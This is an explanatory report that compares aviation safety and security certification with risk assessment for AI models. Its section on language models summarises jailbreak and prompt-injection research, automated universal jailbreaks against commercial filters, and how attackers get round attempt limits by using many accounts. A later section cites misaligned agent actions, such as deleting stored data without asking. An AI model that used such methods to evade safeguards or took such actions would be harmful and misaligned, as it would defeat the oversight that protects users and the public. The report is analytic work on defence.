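Regulators deal with deliberate electronic attacks in a separate security assessment. In Europe, EASA's *AMC 20-42 Airworthiness information security risk assessment* (2020) accepts a family of industry standards for it. DO-326A describes the process, DO-356A gives methods, and DO-355 covers security after the aircraft enters service. EUROCAE publishes equivalent documents. DO-326A now has a newer edition, DO-326B. EUROCAE's *Discussions related to Aeronautical Information System Security (AISS) Standards* (2026), which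 answers manufacturers' questions, refers to the new edition alongside DO-356A.

In outline, EASA expects an applicant to:

1. Describe the product's security environment and identify what needs protection.
2. Trace the paths by which an attacker could reach it.
3. Work out how a successful attack would affect safety.
4. Judge what level of threat could still cause that effect despite the existing protection.
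5. Decide whether the combination of severity and difficulty is acceptable, and if not, add protection and repeat the assessment.

The two assessments share a scale of severity but differ in most other respects:

| | Safety assessment | Security assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Causes considered | Failures, errors and external events | Deliberate, unauthorised electronic interference |
| Severity of the effect | Classes from minor to catastrophic | The same classes |
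| What engineers weigh against severity | Average probability per flight hour | Difficulty of the attack |
| Typical evidence | Failure rates, fault trees, common cause analysis | Attack paths, reviews, tests from an attacker's point of view |

Suppose mechanics use a laptop to load new software into the computers that control an aircraft's elevators. The safety assessment has already established that uncommanded elevator movement could be catastrophic. Security engineers can use that classification, but they then assess what an attacker would need to load a malicious program, rather than estimate how many times per billion flight hours someone will do it. The risk is unacceptable if a stolen laptop is enough, but it may be acceptable if the attacker would also need a secret digital key and physical access to the aircraft.

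EASA sets no universal boundary between acceptable and unacceptable risks. A threat with a major safety effect might be unacceptable on a large airplane but acceptable on a large helicopter. This approach avoids inventing an attack frequency that nobody can measure, but it relies heavily on judgement. Two assessors may disagree about how difficult an attack is, and no service record would settle the disagreement. Engineers can also overlook an attack path, just as they can overlook a failure condition.

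The difficulty of an attack also changes over time, for example when equipment becomes cheaper or someone publishes a method. EASA therefore expects manufacturers to assess threats they did not foresee during certification. If they find an unacceptable threat, they must tell operators and the authority how to reduce the risk. An airliner can thus need a new security assessment even if its design has not changed.

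### The rules in Europe and the United States

EASA added cybersecurity to its standards for large airplanes in July 2020. The FAA has required similar protection since 2009, starting with the Boeing 787 program, but through special conditions for individual designs. These generally require manufacturers to protect systems against unauthorised access, prevent harmful changes to equipment needed for safe flight, and set procedures to maintain the protection.

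The FAA's *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024) proposed replacing these conditions with a general rule, section 25.1319. The agency had found its existing regulations, including section 25.1309, "inadequate and inappropriate" for the vulnerabilities of connected aircraft. Under the proposal, applicants would have to identify, assess and mitigate security risks that could affect safety. They would consider how severe an attack's effects would be and how likely someone is to exploit each weakness, but the FAA did not propose a limit on that likelihood per flight hour.

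By 1 June 2026, the FAA had not sent a final rule to the White House budget office for approval, according to Chemical Facility Security News (2026), a blog that follows security regulation. The FAA was still writing special conditions that month. PolicyRisk's *FAA Issues Hack-Proof Rules for Falcon 900EX Jet* describes a set that took effect on 18 June for Honeywell's work on a Dassault business jet. New designs still face security requirements during the delay, since the proposal mainly turns existing practice into a general rule.

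The FAA's proposed security rule covers malware and unauthorised changes to data, but not physical attacks or electromagnetic jamming, in which someone drowns out a radio signal. The FAA's definition of an external event also excludes jamming. Engineers still have to consider what happens if satellite navigation stops working, because functional hazard assessment covers the loss of a function whatever the cause. But they may judge the severity correctly and still greatly underestimate how often the loss happens.

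### Jamming and false navigation signals

Satellite navigation shows how quickly the operating distribution can change. GPS and similar systems use weak signals that a transmitter on the ground can overpower. Jamming makes the signal unusable, which pilots usually notice at once. Spoofing replaces the signal with a fake one, so the receiver computes a false position, sometimes without warning in the cockpit.

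IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) gives figures from flight data that more than 300 operators share. GPS signal losses rose from 28.1 per 1,000 flights in 2021 to 56.1 in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. If those flights averaged 2.5 hours, the 2025 rate was about 23 losses per 1,000 flight hours. That is more than 20 times the FAA's limit for even a minor failure condition, although its limits don't apply to interference from outside the aircraft.

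These figures include accidental interference and natural causes such as solar storms, so they don't measure attacks alone. They also count lost signals, so they may miss cases in which a receiver accepted a false one. IATA is developing a separate measure for spoofing. In its incident database, jamming incidents rose by 67 percent and spoofing incidents by 193 percent from 2023 to 2025, according to Creamer Media's *IATA highlights current significant threats to civil aviation* (2026). Better reporting may account for some of that increase.

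Interference is concentrated around conflict zones, including parts of the Middle East, the Black Sea and the Baltic, so an average over all flights hides where the danger is. IATA considers military forces the most significant source of deliberate interference. Interference can also affect many aircraft at once. On 9 November 2026, suspected jamming disrupted GPS for dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands and nearby airspace (Noëth, 2026, *Dozens of aircraft affected by suspected GPS jamming over The Netherlands*). A fault tree for one aircraft would not show how hard it is for controllers to help dozens of crews at the same time.

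A single false signal can affect several safety systems that a fault tree might treat separately. According to IATA, interference can degrade the computed position, the aircraft's position broadcasts and some text communication with controllers. It can also cause false "pull up" alerts from the terrain warning system or prevent real ones. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, receivers exposed to interference often took more than 30 minutes to recover, so the problem can continue after the aircraft has left the area.

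The best protection is a position source that does not depend on satellite signals. IATA advises crews to compare the satellite position with ground radio beacons, inertial navigation (which tracks the aircraft's own movements) and information from controllers. This comparison is more useful than a second satellite receiver, but it takes time and attention, and it depends on pilots suspecting that something is wrong.

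European regulators expect interference with satellite navigation to continue for the foreseeable future. The *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026), by the regulator EASA and the air traffic coordinator EUROCONTROL, concludes that technical fixes for every aircraft type are impossible in the short term. For the next three years, the plan relies mainly on procedures, monitoring and conventional radio beacons. Standards groups are working on receivers that recover once they leave the affected area, and have begun to consider antennas that are more resistant to interference.

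In July 2026, EASA (2026) updated its safety bulletin on the problem. Among other changes, it added standard phrases for pilots and controllers to use during interference, and guidance on electronic flight bags, the portable devices that hold pilots' charts and other information.

American auditors found larger gaps. GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* reported in September 2026 that the FAA had identified spoofing and jamming as threats but had not finished assessing the risks or the possible protections. GAO also found that someone could forge text messages between pilots and controllers, for example to cancel a flight's clearance. The Transportation Department accepted all nine of GAO's recommendations.

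The FAA also lacks the equipment to detect all such interference as it happens, partly because of its budget, so it investigates only after someone reports a problem. GAO's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* describes spoofing around Dallas in 2022 that delayed more than 230 departures. Pilots used ground-based navigation and radar guidance instead. The incident shows that an independent backup can prevent an attack from causing an accident.

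### Weaknesses in collision-avoidance equipment

Airliners carry a system called TCAS II, which exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend if a collision seems likely. In January 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2025) issued an advisory on two weaknesses in TCAS II that researchers from Italy and Switzerland had reported.

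CISA's *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II* describes two weaknesses. In the first, false signals could make nonexistent aircraft appear on the display and might trigger unnecessary instructions. This weakness had no fix when CISA published the advisory. The second could let an attacker switch off the instructions, but operators can remove it by upgrading the aircraft's transponder or moving to a newer collision-avoidance system.

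Both weaknesses come from the TCAS II standard, so equipment that works as specified can still have them. A second unit built to the same standard would not help. More thorough checks that the software meets its requirements would not help either, because under those requirements the equipment accepts messages whose origin it cannot verify.

CISA judged that attackers were unlikely to exploit either weakness outside a laboratory, because an attack would require very specific conditions. It knew of no real attacks. It was judging difficulty, as EASA's security assessments do, and did not calculate a rate per flight hour. It scored the severity of the two weaknesses at 6.1 and 8.2 out of 10, based on what an attacker would have to do and what damage could follow. Such grading is uncertain, as the advisory's text describes both attacks as highly complex, but the score for the more severe one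 assumes low complexity.

### Language models and adaptive attackers

An attacker has to reach an airliner's sensors or networks before choosing their inputs. Choosing the input is a normal part of using an AI language model, and anyone with an account can type whatever they like. Some attackers use "jailbreaks", inputs that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Others need no account because they use "prompt injection", placing instructions in a web page or document that the model will read while working for someone else.

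Developers have often tested defences against a fixed collection of known attacks. Such a test samples from past attackers, just as an ordinary reliability test samples from normal use, so it does not show what happens when someone studies the defence and adapts. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tailored attacks to each of 12 published defences. Attack success rates had been near zero in the original tests of most of these defences, but the tailored attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them.

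These were mainly research defences, and the researchers had considerable computing power. Commercial systems can combine several layers of protection. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested filters that the AI company Anthropic built to screen a model's inputs and outputs. In an automated test, the filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. Anthropic then invited the public to attack a version of the system in a challenge with eight levels. Four of the 339 participants passed all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak, a single approach that worked at every level.

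The filters stopped nearly all participants, which supports the claim that they greatly reduced the number of people who could misuse the model, but not the claim that nobody could. By the end of 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Some defences were nevertheless becoming much harder to break. The institute's experts needed about 10 minutes to get past one model's safeguards on biological misuse, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later.

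Making attackers search longer for a jailbreak offers less protection if they can automate the search. Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, reported an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's filters and also defeated the input filter on OpenAI's GPT-5. The attack needed no inside knowledge of either system. Later models and filters may resist it, but passing a test that includes this attack will be weak evidence that they can resist the next one.

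### Can access limits and monitoring make attacks improbable?

A developer could reply that an attack may be possible but unlikely. Attackers need time, skill and access, and they risk detection. If a developer can limit attempts and respond quickly to the few that succeed, serious failures might be rare. Regulators accept a similar argument when they approve an airliner on the grounds that an attack would be too difficult.

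The arithmetic shows what the argument requires. Suppose that a defence blocks 99.9 percent of attempts, and that each attempt has an independent chance of success:

| Attempts | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

If the developer closes an account after ten attempts, an attacker with one account has a 1 percent chance of succeeding. An attacker who can open 100 accounts has a 63 percent chance, and so does a group of 100 people with one account each. The limit therefore works only if new accounts are hard to get, or if the developer can tell when one person controls many of them.

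Real attempts aren't independent. Attackers learn from each refusal, which raises their chances, but their search also leaves a pattern. Davies and colleagues found their attack hard to stop in a single exchange, but the filters flagged many attempts during the search for a jailbreak. They concluded that developers need to monitor groups of interactions as well as individual ones. A developer who blocked the search early could prevent an attack that the filters would eventually have missed.

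This protection is weaker once someone has found a jailbreak. If they publish it, others can use it without repeating the search, and the developer has to fix the flaw before many people use it. A few successes may be tolerable if the result is an offensive joke, because the developer can fix the flaw afterwards, but a later fix may be useless if one success could give someone essential help with a weapon capable of killing thousands.

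How difficult and expensive an attack is also depends on the attacker. CISA could reasonably expect few people to attack collision-avoidance equipment. Armed forces, however, had the means and a reason to interfere with satellite navigation, and the number of GPS signal losses per 1,000 flights doubled between 2021 and 2024. An AI developer who argues that attacks are too difficult or expensive to be likely therefore has to say which attackers that estimate covers, and revise it as their tools improve.

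Some developers publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model without an account or external filters and search, unseen by the developer, for inputs that make it fail. Access limits and monitoring then offer no protection, and the developer cannot withdraw copies already downloaded.

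## How are aviation regulators treating machine-learned components?

Regulators are preparing to approve machine-learned components, but at first only ones that don't change in service and that perform functions whose failure would do limited harm. Most of these components are neural networks. A neural network turns numbers, such as the pixels of a camera image, into other numbers, such as the position of another aircraft, through layers of simple arithmetic that depend on thousands or millions of weights. In supervised learning, a training program adjusts the weights until the network's answers come close to the known answers for a large set of examples. Developers can then freeze the weights and install the network like other software, but they can't explain why each weight has its value.

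### Why a neural network fits DO-178C badly

Suppose a manufacturer wants a camera system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft. Its engineers can write the high-level requirement, such as detecting any aircraft within two miles, but not a low-level requirement that tells a programmer which patterns of pixels are an aircraft. Instead, they collect labelled images, which serve as much of the specification. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) write in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* that data essentially determine the behaviour of a learned component, while instructions determine that of a conventional one. If the collection has no pictures of aircraft in front of a low sun, the specification has a gap, like the missing flap setting in the elevator program, and a reviewer who reads only the written requirements will not see it.

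Trace links don't help either. The code that runs a network is short, and a reviewer can trace it to an instruction to multiply inputs by weights and add up the results. But with different weights, the same code could detect birds or runway markings. The network detects aircraft because of its weights, and no single weight corresponds to a requirement.

Developers use structural coverage to find code that their tests missed. But a neural network does nearly the same arithmetic on every input, so a single test case can achieve 100 percent coverage, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. According to 2023 slides by the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, such coverage also doesn't reveal unintended behaviour or missing requirements and data.

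The networks that regulators are considering are frozen, so, like any other program, they give the same output whenever they receive the same input. Calling them non-deterministic, as people sometimes do, is therefore misleading. The difficulty is that nobody can work out from the weights which inputs will make them go wrong.

### Setting the domain and collecting the data

Regulators want developers to start by defining an operational design domain, the conditions in which the component is supposed to work. For the traffic detector, this might cover daylight, a minimum visibility, a range of distances and closing speeds, and one model of camera. The definition determines what data the developers need. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA treats a model's output as intended behaviour inside the domain and unintended behaviour outside it, and expects the data to cover all valid input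 values.

That is feasible when the input is a handful of measurements, but much harder when it is an image. One experimental network for steering an aircraft along a runway takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels, each containing 216,000 numbers. Developers can list weather conditions and times of day, but they can only sample the images that might occur in each.

EASA's guidance sets objectives for data, under which developers have to define how complete, accurate and correctly labelled the data must be and verify that they meet those requirements. Developers use separate data sets for training, tuning the design and final testing, because a network can do well on examples it has seen and badly on new ones. They must also be able to reconstruct how they produced each version of the model, from the raw data to the final weights.

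### Learning assurance

EASA calls the whole effort learning assurance, the counterpart of development assurance for a component that learns from data. It is planned work to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The component must also generalise, meaning it performs well on new inputs from its domain, and be robust to small disturbances. EASA developed the idea with the Swiss company Daedalean and describes their joint report as the first major step in defining it.

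The process adds a stage between the system requirements and the ordinary software work:

1. Engineers write requirements for the learned component, including its domain and the performance it must reach.
2. They collect, label and check the data.
3. They train the model and measure its performance on data that played no part in training.
4. They convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer and show that the conversion has not degraded it. Rounding the weights to save memory, for example, could change some outputs.
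5. They develop and test the resulting software under DO-178C, then check the component again in the complete system.

EASA also asks for quantified limits on how much worse the model could perform on new inputs than on the test data. Such limits are weak, as the earlier arithmetic for failure-free testing shows. If the traffic detector gives no wrong output on a million independent test images, then with 99 percent confidence it is wrong on no more than about 4.6 images in a million. At ten images a second, that still allows a wrong output about every six hours, while the limit for a major failure condition is once in 100,000 hours.

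Designers can partly close this gap by combining several images before trusting a result. But consecutive images are almost identical, so a detector that misses an aircraft against a bright cloud will probably miss it again a tenth of a second later.

The two main regulators disagree about how much weight to give the development process. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned that the draft industry standard emphasises development processes over evaluation of the finished model. The FAA wants requirements for measurable characteristics, including the model's expected error, its sensitivity to small input changes and the statistical confidence in its output. It also wants evidence that the deployed system meets those requirements.

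Neither testing nor learning assurance yet provides enough evidence for the most severe failure conditions. Testing cannot establish the very low failure rates these conditions require, and learning assurance has no service record comparable to that of DO-178C.

### Which functions regulators will admit

EASA will initially not accept learned components at development assurance levels A or B, so they can only be used in functions whose failure would have a major effect at worst. The components must be trained offline with supervised learning, so they cannot keep learning in service. EASA also will not relax the requirements of a component's level just because the component is a small part of a larger system.

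The FAA has no such general rule, but its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance takes a similar approach. It distinguishes "learned" AI, whose weights stay fixed, from "learning" AI, which changes in operation, and limits initial approvals to learned AI. It recommends starting with narrow, less critical functions and gaining experience on experimental aircraft, drones or cargo flights. The United Kingdom's military regulator also recommends fixed models within a defined domain, and MAA (2025) notes that system design choices can make the learned component less critical.

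EASA also classifies applications by the role they leave to people. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes Level 1 as assistance, Level 2 as cooperation in which the system acts under human oversight, and Level 3 as advanced automation with little or no real-time human intervention. These numbers are separate from the lettered assurance levels. A Level 1 adviser could still be dangerous if pilots followed bad advice, and the agency warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. The 737 MAX crashes showed the danger of a safety case that assumes pilots will catch a fault.

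### The rules in late 2026

Europe has tried to write general standards before approving products. The United States has started with individual products, settling novel questions in "issue papers" agreed with each applicant. A joint standard from SAE and EUROCAE, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, is meant to bring the two approaches together.

| Document | Purpose | Status |
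|---|---|---|
| EASA AI Roadmap 2.0 | Plans guidance, research and rules | Published in May 2023 |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | Guides early applicants at AI Levels 1 and 2 | Published in March 2024 |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 3 | Adds Level 3 and more AI techniques | Draft published in June 2026; comments closed in August |
| EASA proposal NPA 2025-07 | Sets general standards for trustworthy AI | Comments closed in March 2026; EASA's responses still awaited in September |
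| EASA's second proposal | Applies those standards to each field of aviation | Still to come in September 2026 |
| FAA Roadmap for AI Safety Assurance | Sets principles for case-by-case approval | Published in 2024, without detailed certification rules |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Gives a shared process for learned components | Draft, with a June 2026 target; publication unconfirmed |

EASA wrote its first proposal in response to the European Union's AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk AI systems. The proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work with them (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). Until final rules exist, EASA can apply its concept papers through special conditions for individual projects. The latest draft paper extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, and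 to operations where the human user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026).

The joint standard has been delayed. The committee began work in 2019, and EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* page once gave the end of 2025 as the target. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of committee slides, reports that a first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments and gives a new target of June 2026. A later EUROCAE listing still calls the document a draft with that target. EASA had worried that the standard would come too late to support EASA's rules.

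The committee has kept the first edition narrow. Applicants could not use it above Level C, because members have not agreed on guidance for Levels A and B. It also leaves out human factors and information security, for which the committee has set up separate groups. Both matter for a system that uses camera images to advise pilots. Reinforcement learning is left for a second edition.

### Proofs about collision-avoidance networks

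Testing can only sample a network's inputs, but researchers have proved that some small networks have certain properties over whole ranges of inputs. The best-known case comes from ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems intended to succeed TCAS II. Its designers calculate in advance a large table that scores every possible advisory for each combination of distance, direction and speed, and the system chooses the advisory with the best score.

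The table in an early prototype of ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft, took up more than two gigabytes, which is a lot for an aircraft's computer. In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Lopez and colleagues (2016) trained a neural network to reproduce such a table and cut the storage about a thousandfold. This is an unusually favourable use of machine learning, because the table contains the desired answer at every grid point. The developers still need to know what the network does between those points and where it departs from the table.

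*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) examined a version with 45 networks. Each has five inputs, five possible advisories and 300 internal units. A unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. If an analyst knew which units were at zero, the network would reduce to linear equations, which are easy to solve. But each unit can be at zero or not, so 300 units give 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. The Reluplex program searches for an input that breaks a stated property and splits the problem into cases only where it has to. If it can rule out every case, the property holds for all inputs in the specified range.

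One property concerns an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, with both moving at more than 950 feet per second. The researchers proved for 42 networks that "clear of conflict", the advice to do nothing, never gets the best score under these conditions. Together the proofs took just under eight hours. Proving another property, about a distant and much slower intruder, took about 110 hours for 41 networks, and the program ran out of time on the other four. In one case the program found a counterexample, an input for which the network gave advice the property ruled out.

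Those times have since fallen sharply. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, reported a method that was on average about 200 times faster than Reluplex. It settled one property in four hours that Reluplex had failed to settle in more than five days. By 2021, the best programs in an annual verification competition could answer nearly all of 186 questions about these networks in under two minutes each.

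Faster proofs still establish only narrow properties. The head-on property guarantees that the network will advise a turn, but not that the turn will be in the right direction. Each proof also covers a single decision, whereas avoiding a collision takes a series of decisions, each of which changes the next input. The proofs usually assume exact arithmetic too, while real computers round their results. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding errors to construct inputs that violated properties a verifier had reported as proved for image-recognition networks.

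In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the whole sequence of decisions. Even assuming perfect sensors, immediate and ideal turns, and an intruder that flies straight, they found situations in which the aircraft following the networks' advice collided with the intruder. This does not contradict the earlier proofs, since nobody had proved that the networks prevent collisions. The result applies to the compressed prototype and does not show whether the ACAS X tables are safe.

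A worst-case guarantee is therefore possible for a network with five numerical inputs, and it is valuable within its limits. For a network that takes camera images, the harder step is specifying which inputs to check before the computation, because nobody can mathematically define the set of all images that contain an aircraft.

### Surrounding the network with a simple monitor

Another approach, often called runtime assurance, is to assume that the network may be wrong and limit the harm. A simple monitor, developed to the level that the hazard requires, checks the network's behaviour and hands control to an equally well-assured backup if that behaviour goes outside safe limits. Most of the safety argument then depends on the monitor and the backup, which engineers can assure by ordinary methods. Rushby analysed a similar pairing of a complex program with a simple monitor.

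Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) proposed a version of this for collision avoidance in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*. Their design keeps part of the original table and uses it in regions where analysis cannot show that the network's advice is acceptable. This saves less memory than using the network alone but provides a stronger guarantee.

Before engineers can set the limit at which a monitor brakes a taxiing aircraft, they have to know the fastest sideways drift that the machine-learned component could cause. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) examines a network that uses a wing-mounted camera to estimate how far an uncrewed aircraft is from the runway centreline. The aim was to keep the aircraft within two metres of the centreline. Suppose an independent position sensor triggers the brakes at two metres,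 the pavement ends at 15 metres, and stopping takes eight seconds. If the aircraft drifts sideways at one metre per second, it stops ten metres from the centreline, still on the pavement. At two metres per second, it would end up 18 metres away, on the grass.

The monitor also needs a source of information that doesn't share the network's weaknesses. Asaadi and colleagues included a check for camera images unlike the training data, because their earlier work had shown that unusual images could cause the network to make errors. This check helps, but it is statistical and can miss a familiar-looking image that the network gets wrong. A separate position sensor can detect incorrect steering whatever the image looks like.

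A taxiing aircraft can stop as a safe fallback, but in flight the backup has to keep flying the aircraft safely from whatever state the network has left it in. During an approach, the aircraft may be able to climb away and try again if the monitor reacts early enough. In the last seconds before a collision, there may be no safe default, since turning and holding course can both be fatal. A monitor also cannot easily detect that a traffic detector has missed an aircraft, because that requires radar or another independent way of finding the same aircraft.

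If a detector only assists pilots, the fallback is the pilots' own lookout, which they would have needed anyway. That is a good reason to start with such systems, although the fallback weakens if pilots come to trust the detector and look outside less. Level 3 operations with no human present don't have this fallback. The manufacturer would then need either an assured automatic backup or enough evidence to use the network without one. Neither EASA's initial policy nor the draft standard allows the second option for the most critical functions.

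### Learned components approved so far

The clearest American precedent is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude. It replaces a slower conventional calculation, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins and the FAA classed it at Level D, the level for software whose failure would have minor effects. Collins submitted a description of the network and its domain, the training data and process, and test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper setting out how such evidence could show compliance. The approval settles the method of showing compliance but does not by itself show that the product is in service.

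AIN (2025) reported that Daedalean was working with both regulators to certify two camera-based traffic detectors one level higher, at Level C. PilotEye is for airplanes and Ailumina Vista is for helicopters. In October 2025, the American pilots' association AOPA wrote that no safety-critical AI had yet been certified for civil aviation.

Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal European approvals by the end of 2025. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, wrote that systems that warn pilots of a runway overrun would probably be certified first, followed by traffic detection. EASA's AI programme manager thought a traffic detector might be certified early in 2026, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*. But EASA's September 2026 paper for the Asian and Pacific authorities names no approved airborne product and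 still describes assistance to aircrew as an application "being explored".

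## Can a failure-rate target be set and tested for a general-purpose AI model?

Developers can set and test a failure-rate target for a general-purpose AI model when the failure is fairly common and easy to recognise, but nobody can yet do so for rare, catastrophic failures. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, answer questions, write software and operate other programs, so they lack the narrow domain that aviation regulators require for a component built with machine learning. This makes every step of the aviation method harder.

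### Listing failures and grading their severity

Engineers derive an airliner's failure conditions from its functions. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes a similar approach for AI, based on a method that became prominent in aerospace during the Apollo programme. Analysts trace the paths from each hazard to a harm and estimate how likely and how severe that harm is. The proposal also covers harms to society, because traditional assessments often concentrate on technical failures.

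The classical method assumes that analysts can identify most failures in advance. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), it works for machines with well-understood parts or operating limits, but it suits language models poorly unless analysts adapt it considerably. Language models work in open-ended settings, their outputs can contain hidden errors, and their decision logic is opaque. The paper nevertheless presents the adapted method as a sound basis for further work.

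*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that developing a complete set of risk scenarios is extremely difficult and advises starting with a limited number. That is practical, but setting a target for each listed scenario does not limit the risk from those left out.

Severity is also harder to grade, because it depends on who receives the output. An explanation of how a poison works is harmless when most students read it, but not when someone planning a murder does. When a model acts as an agent, its developer can at least grade the actions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, uses a scale from 0 to 4 to grade misaligned actions, which go against what users or developers want. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such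 as deleting stored data without asking. Level 4 covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan.

Aviation's classes rank failures by their effects, whereas the step from level 3 to level 4 depends on the apparent purpose of an action. An agent that carelessly deleted a hospital's records might therefore stay at level 3, whatever happened to the patients.

### Counting exposure

Aviation measures risk per flight hour. An AI developer could count messages, conversations, tasks or individual actions, and the choice greatly affects the failure rate. If an agent takes 500 actions to complete a task and each action has a one in a million chance of causing serious damage, about one task in 2,000 will cause such damage.

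OpenAI passed a billion active users in August 2026, as CTV News reported, and the company reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* the following month. If each of them sends 20 messages a week, the service answers 24 billion messages a week, or about 1.25 trillion a year. At that rate, it answers 90 million messages in about 38 minutes, while the example fleet from the earlier sections takes 30 years to fly 90 million hours.

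The last column of the table applies the earlier rule for testing without failures, under which 99 percent confidence requires about 4.6 divided by the target rate:

| Failures per message | Expected failures per week | Expected failures per year | Traffic needed to confirm the rate, if nothing fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 24,000 | 1.25 million | 2 minutes |
| One in a billion | 24 | 1,250 | 32 hours |
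| One in a trillion | 0.024 | 1.25 | 3.7 years |
| One in a quadrillion | 0.000024 | 0.00125 | 3,700 years |

A chatbot could therefore gather enough traffic in less than two days to confirm a failure rate of one per billion messages, while flight software would need 4.6 billion hours to confirm a rate of one per billion hours. But someone has to check the chatbot's replies. An automatic grader that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 100,000 would raise 46,000 false alarms among 4.6 billion replies, and reviewers would have to examine them all to establish that none was a real failure.

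As with jailbreaks, 24 failures a week may be tolerable if they are offensive jokes, but not if they give someone decisive help with a mass-casualty weapon. Wrong medical advice is harder to judge. Suppose each failure recommends a dangerously wrong dose of medicine, one recipient in ten takes it, and one in ten of those dies. About 12 people would die each year. Regulators might accept that if good advice from the same model saved many more lives, but they would first want evidence that it did.

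For help with weapons, the average is also misleading, because the failures would be concentrated among the users who ask for it. Suppose one message in a million asks for such help. If the model fails once per billion messages, it helps with one in every 1,000 of those requests, even before anyone searches for wording that works better.

### Choosing a tolerable rate

The British regulators who derived aviation's figure started from the accident rate of existing aircraft. AI has no comparable record of catastrophes, so a regulator would have to choose a figure directly. If it allowed one developer's models to cause a catastrophe once in 1,000 years and, like the British, divided that allowance equally among a hundred failure conditions, each condition could occur once in 100,000 years. At 1.25 trillion messages a year, that is once in about 125 quadrillion messages, and confirming it would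 take 460,000 years of traffic without a failure.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, compare risk thresholds, which define how much risk is too much, with capability thresholds, which define what abilities would make a model too dangerous. They find risk thresholds more principled but harder to evaluate reliably, so they advise companies to set risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. They also consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable.

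Leading developers have mostly adopted the capability thresholds without the numerical risk thresholds. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that they usually express acceptable risk as levels of capability that trigger safeguards, rather than as a likelihood and severity of harm. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or serious injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, whereas aviation's most severe class of harm starts at two deaths. The framework does not specify how probable severe harm may be, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored it 10 percent for expressing risk tolerance in numbers.

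The framework has two main capability thresholds, High and Critical. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach Critical for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Because of that finding, OpenAI encrypted copies of the model, monitored its use of tools and required alignment tests before staff could use it.

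Capability thresholds have a practical advantage because a developer can test what a model can do before releasing it, whereas the probability of harm also depends on who will use the model, what they want and how well others can defend themselves. But a threshold only identifies when a developer needs safeguards. Unlike an aviation target, it doesn't set how often those safeguards may fail.

Many developers also use marginal risk, the risk a model adds above some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* criticises the inconsistent choice of baselines, which include human performance. Moving the baseline can also hide growth in the total risk. If each new model added 5 percent to the risk from the one before, each increase would look small, but the risk would double in about 15 releases.

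### Measuring common failures by replaying conversations

The most direct way to estimate a failure rate before release is to give the new model situations from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this method at OpenAI on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four model releases. They took conversations with an earlier model, cut each off after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another AI model then graded the replies for 20 categories of misbehaviour, such as disallowed sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. After release, they graded the new model's real replies in the same way to check the estimates.

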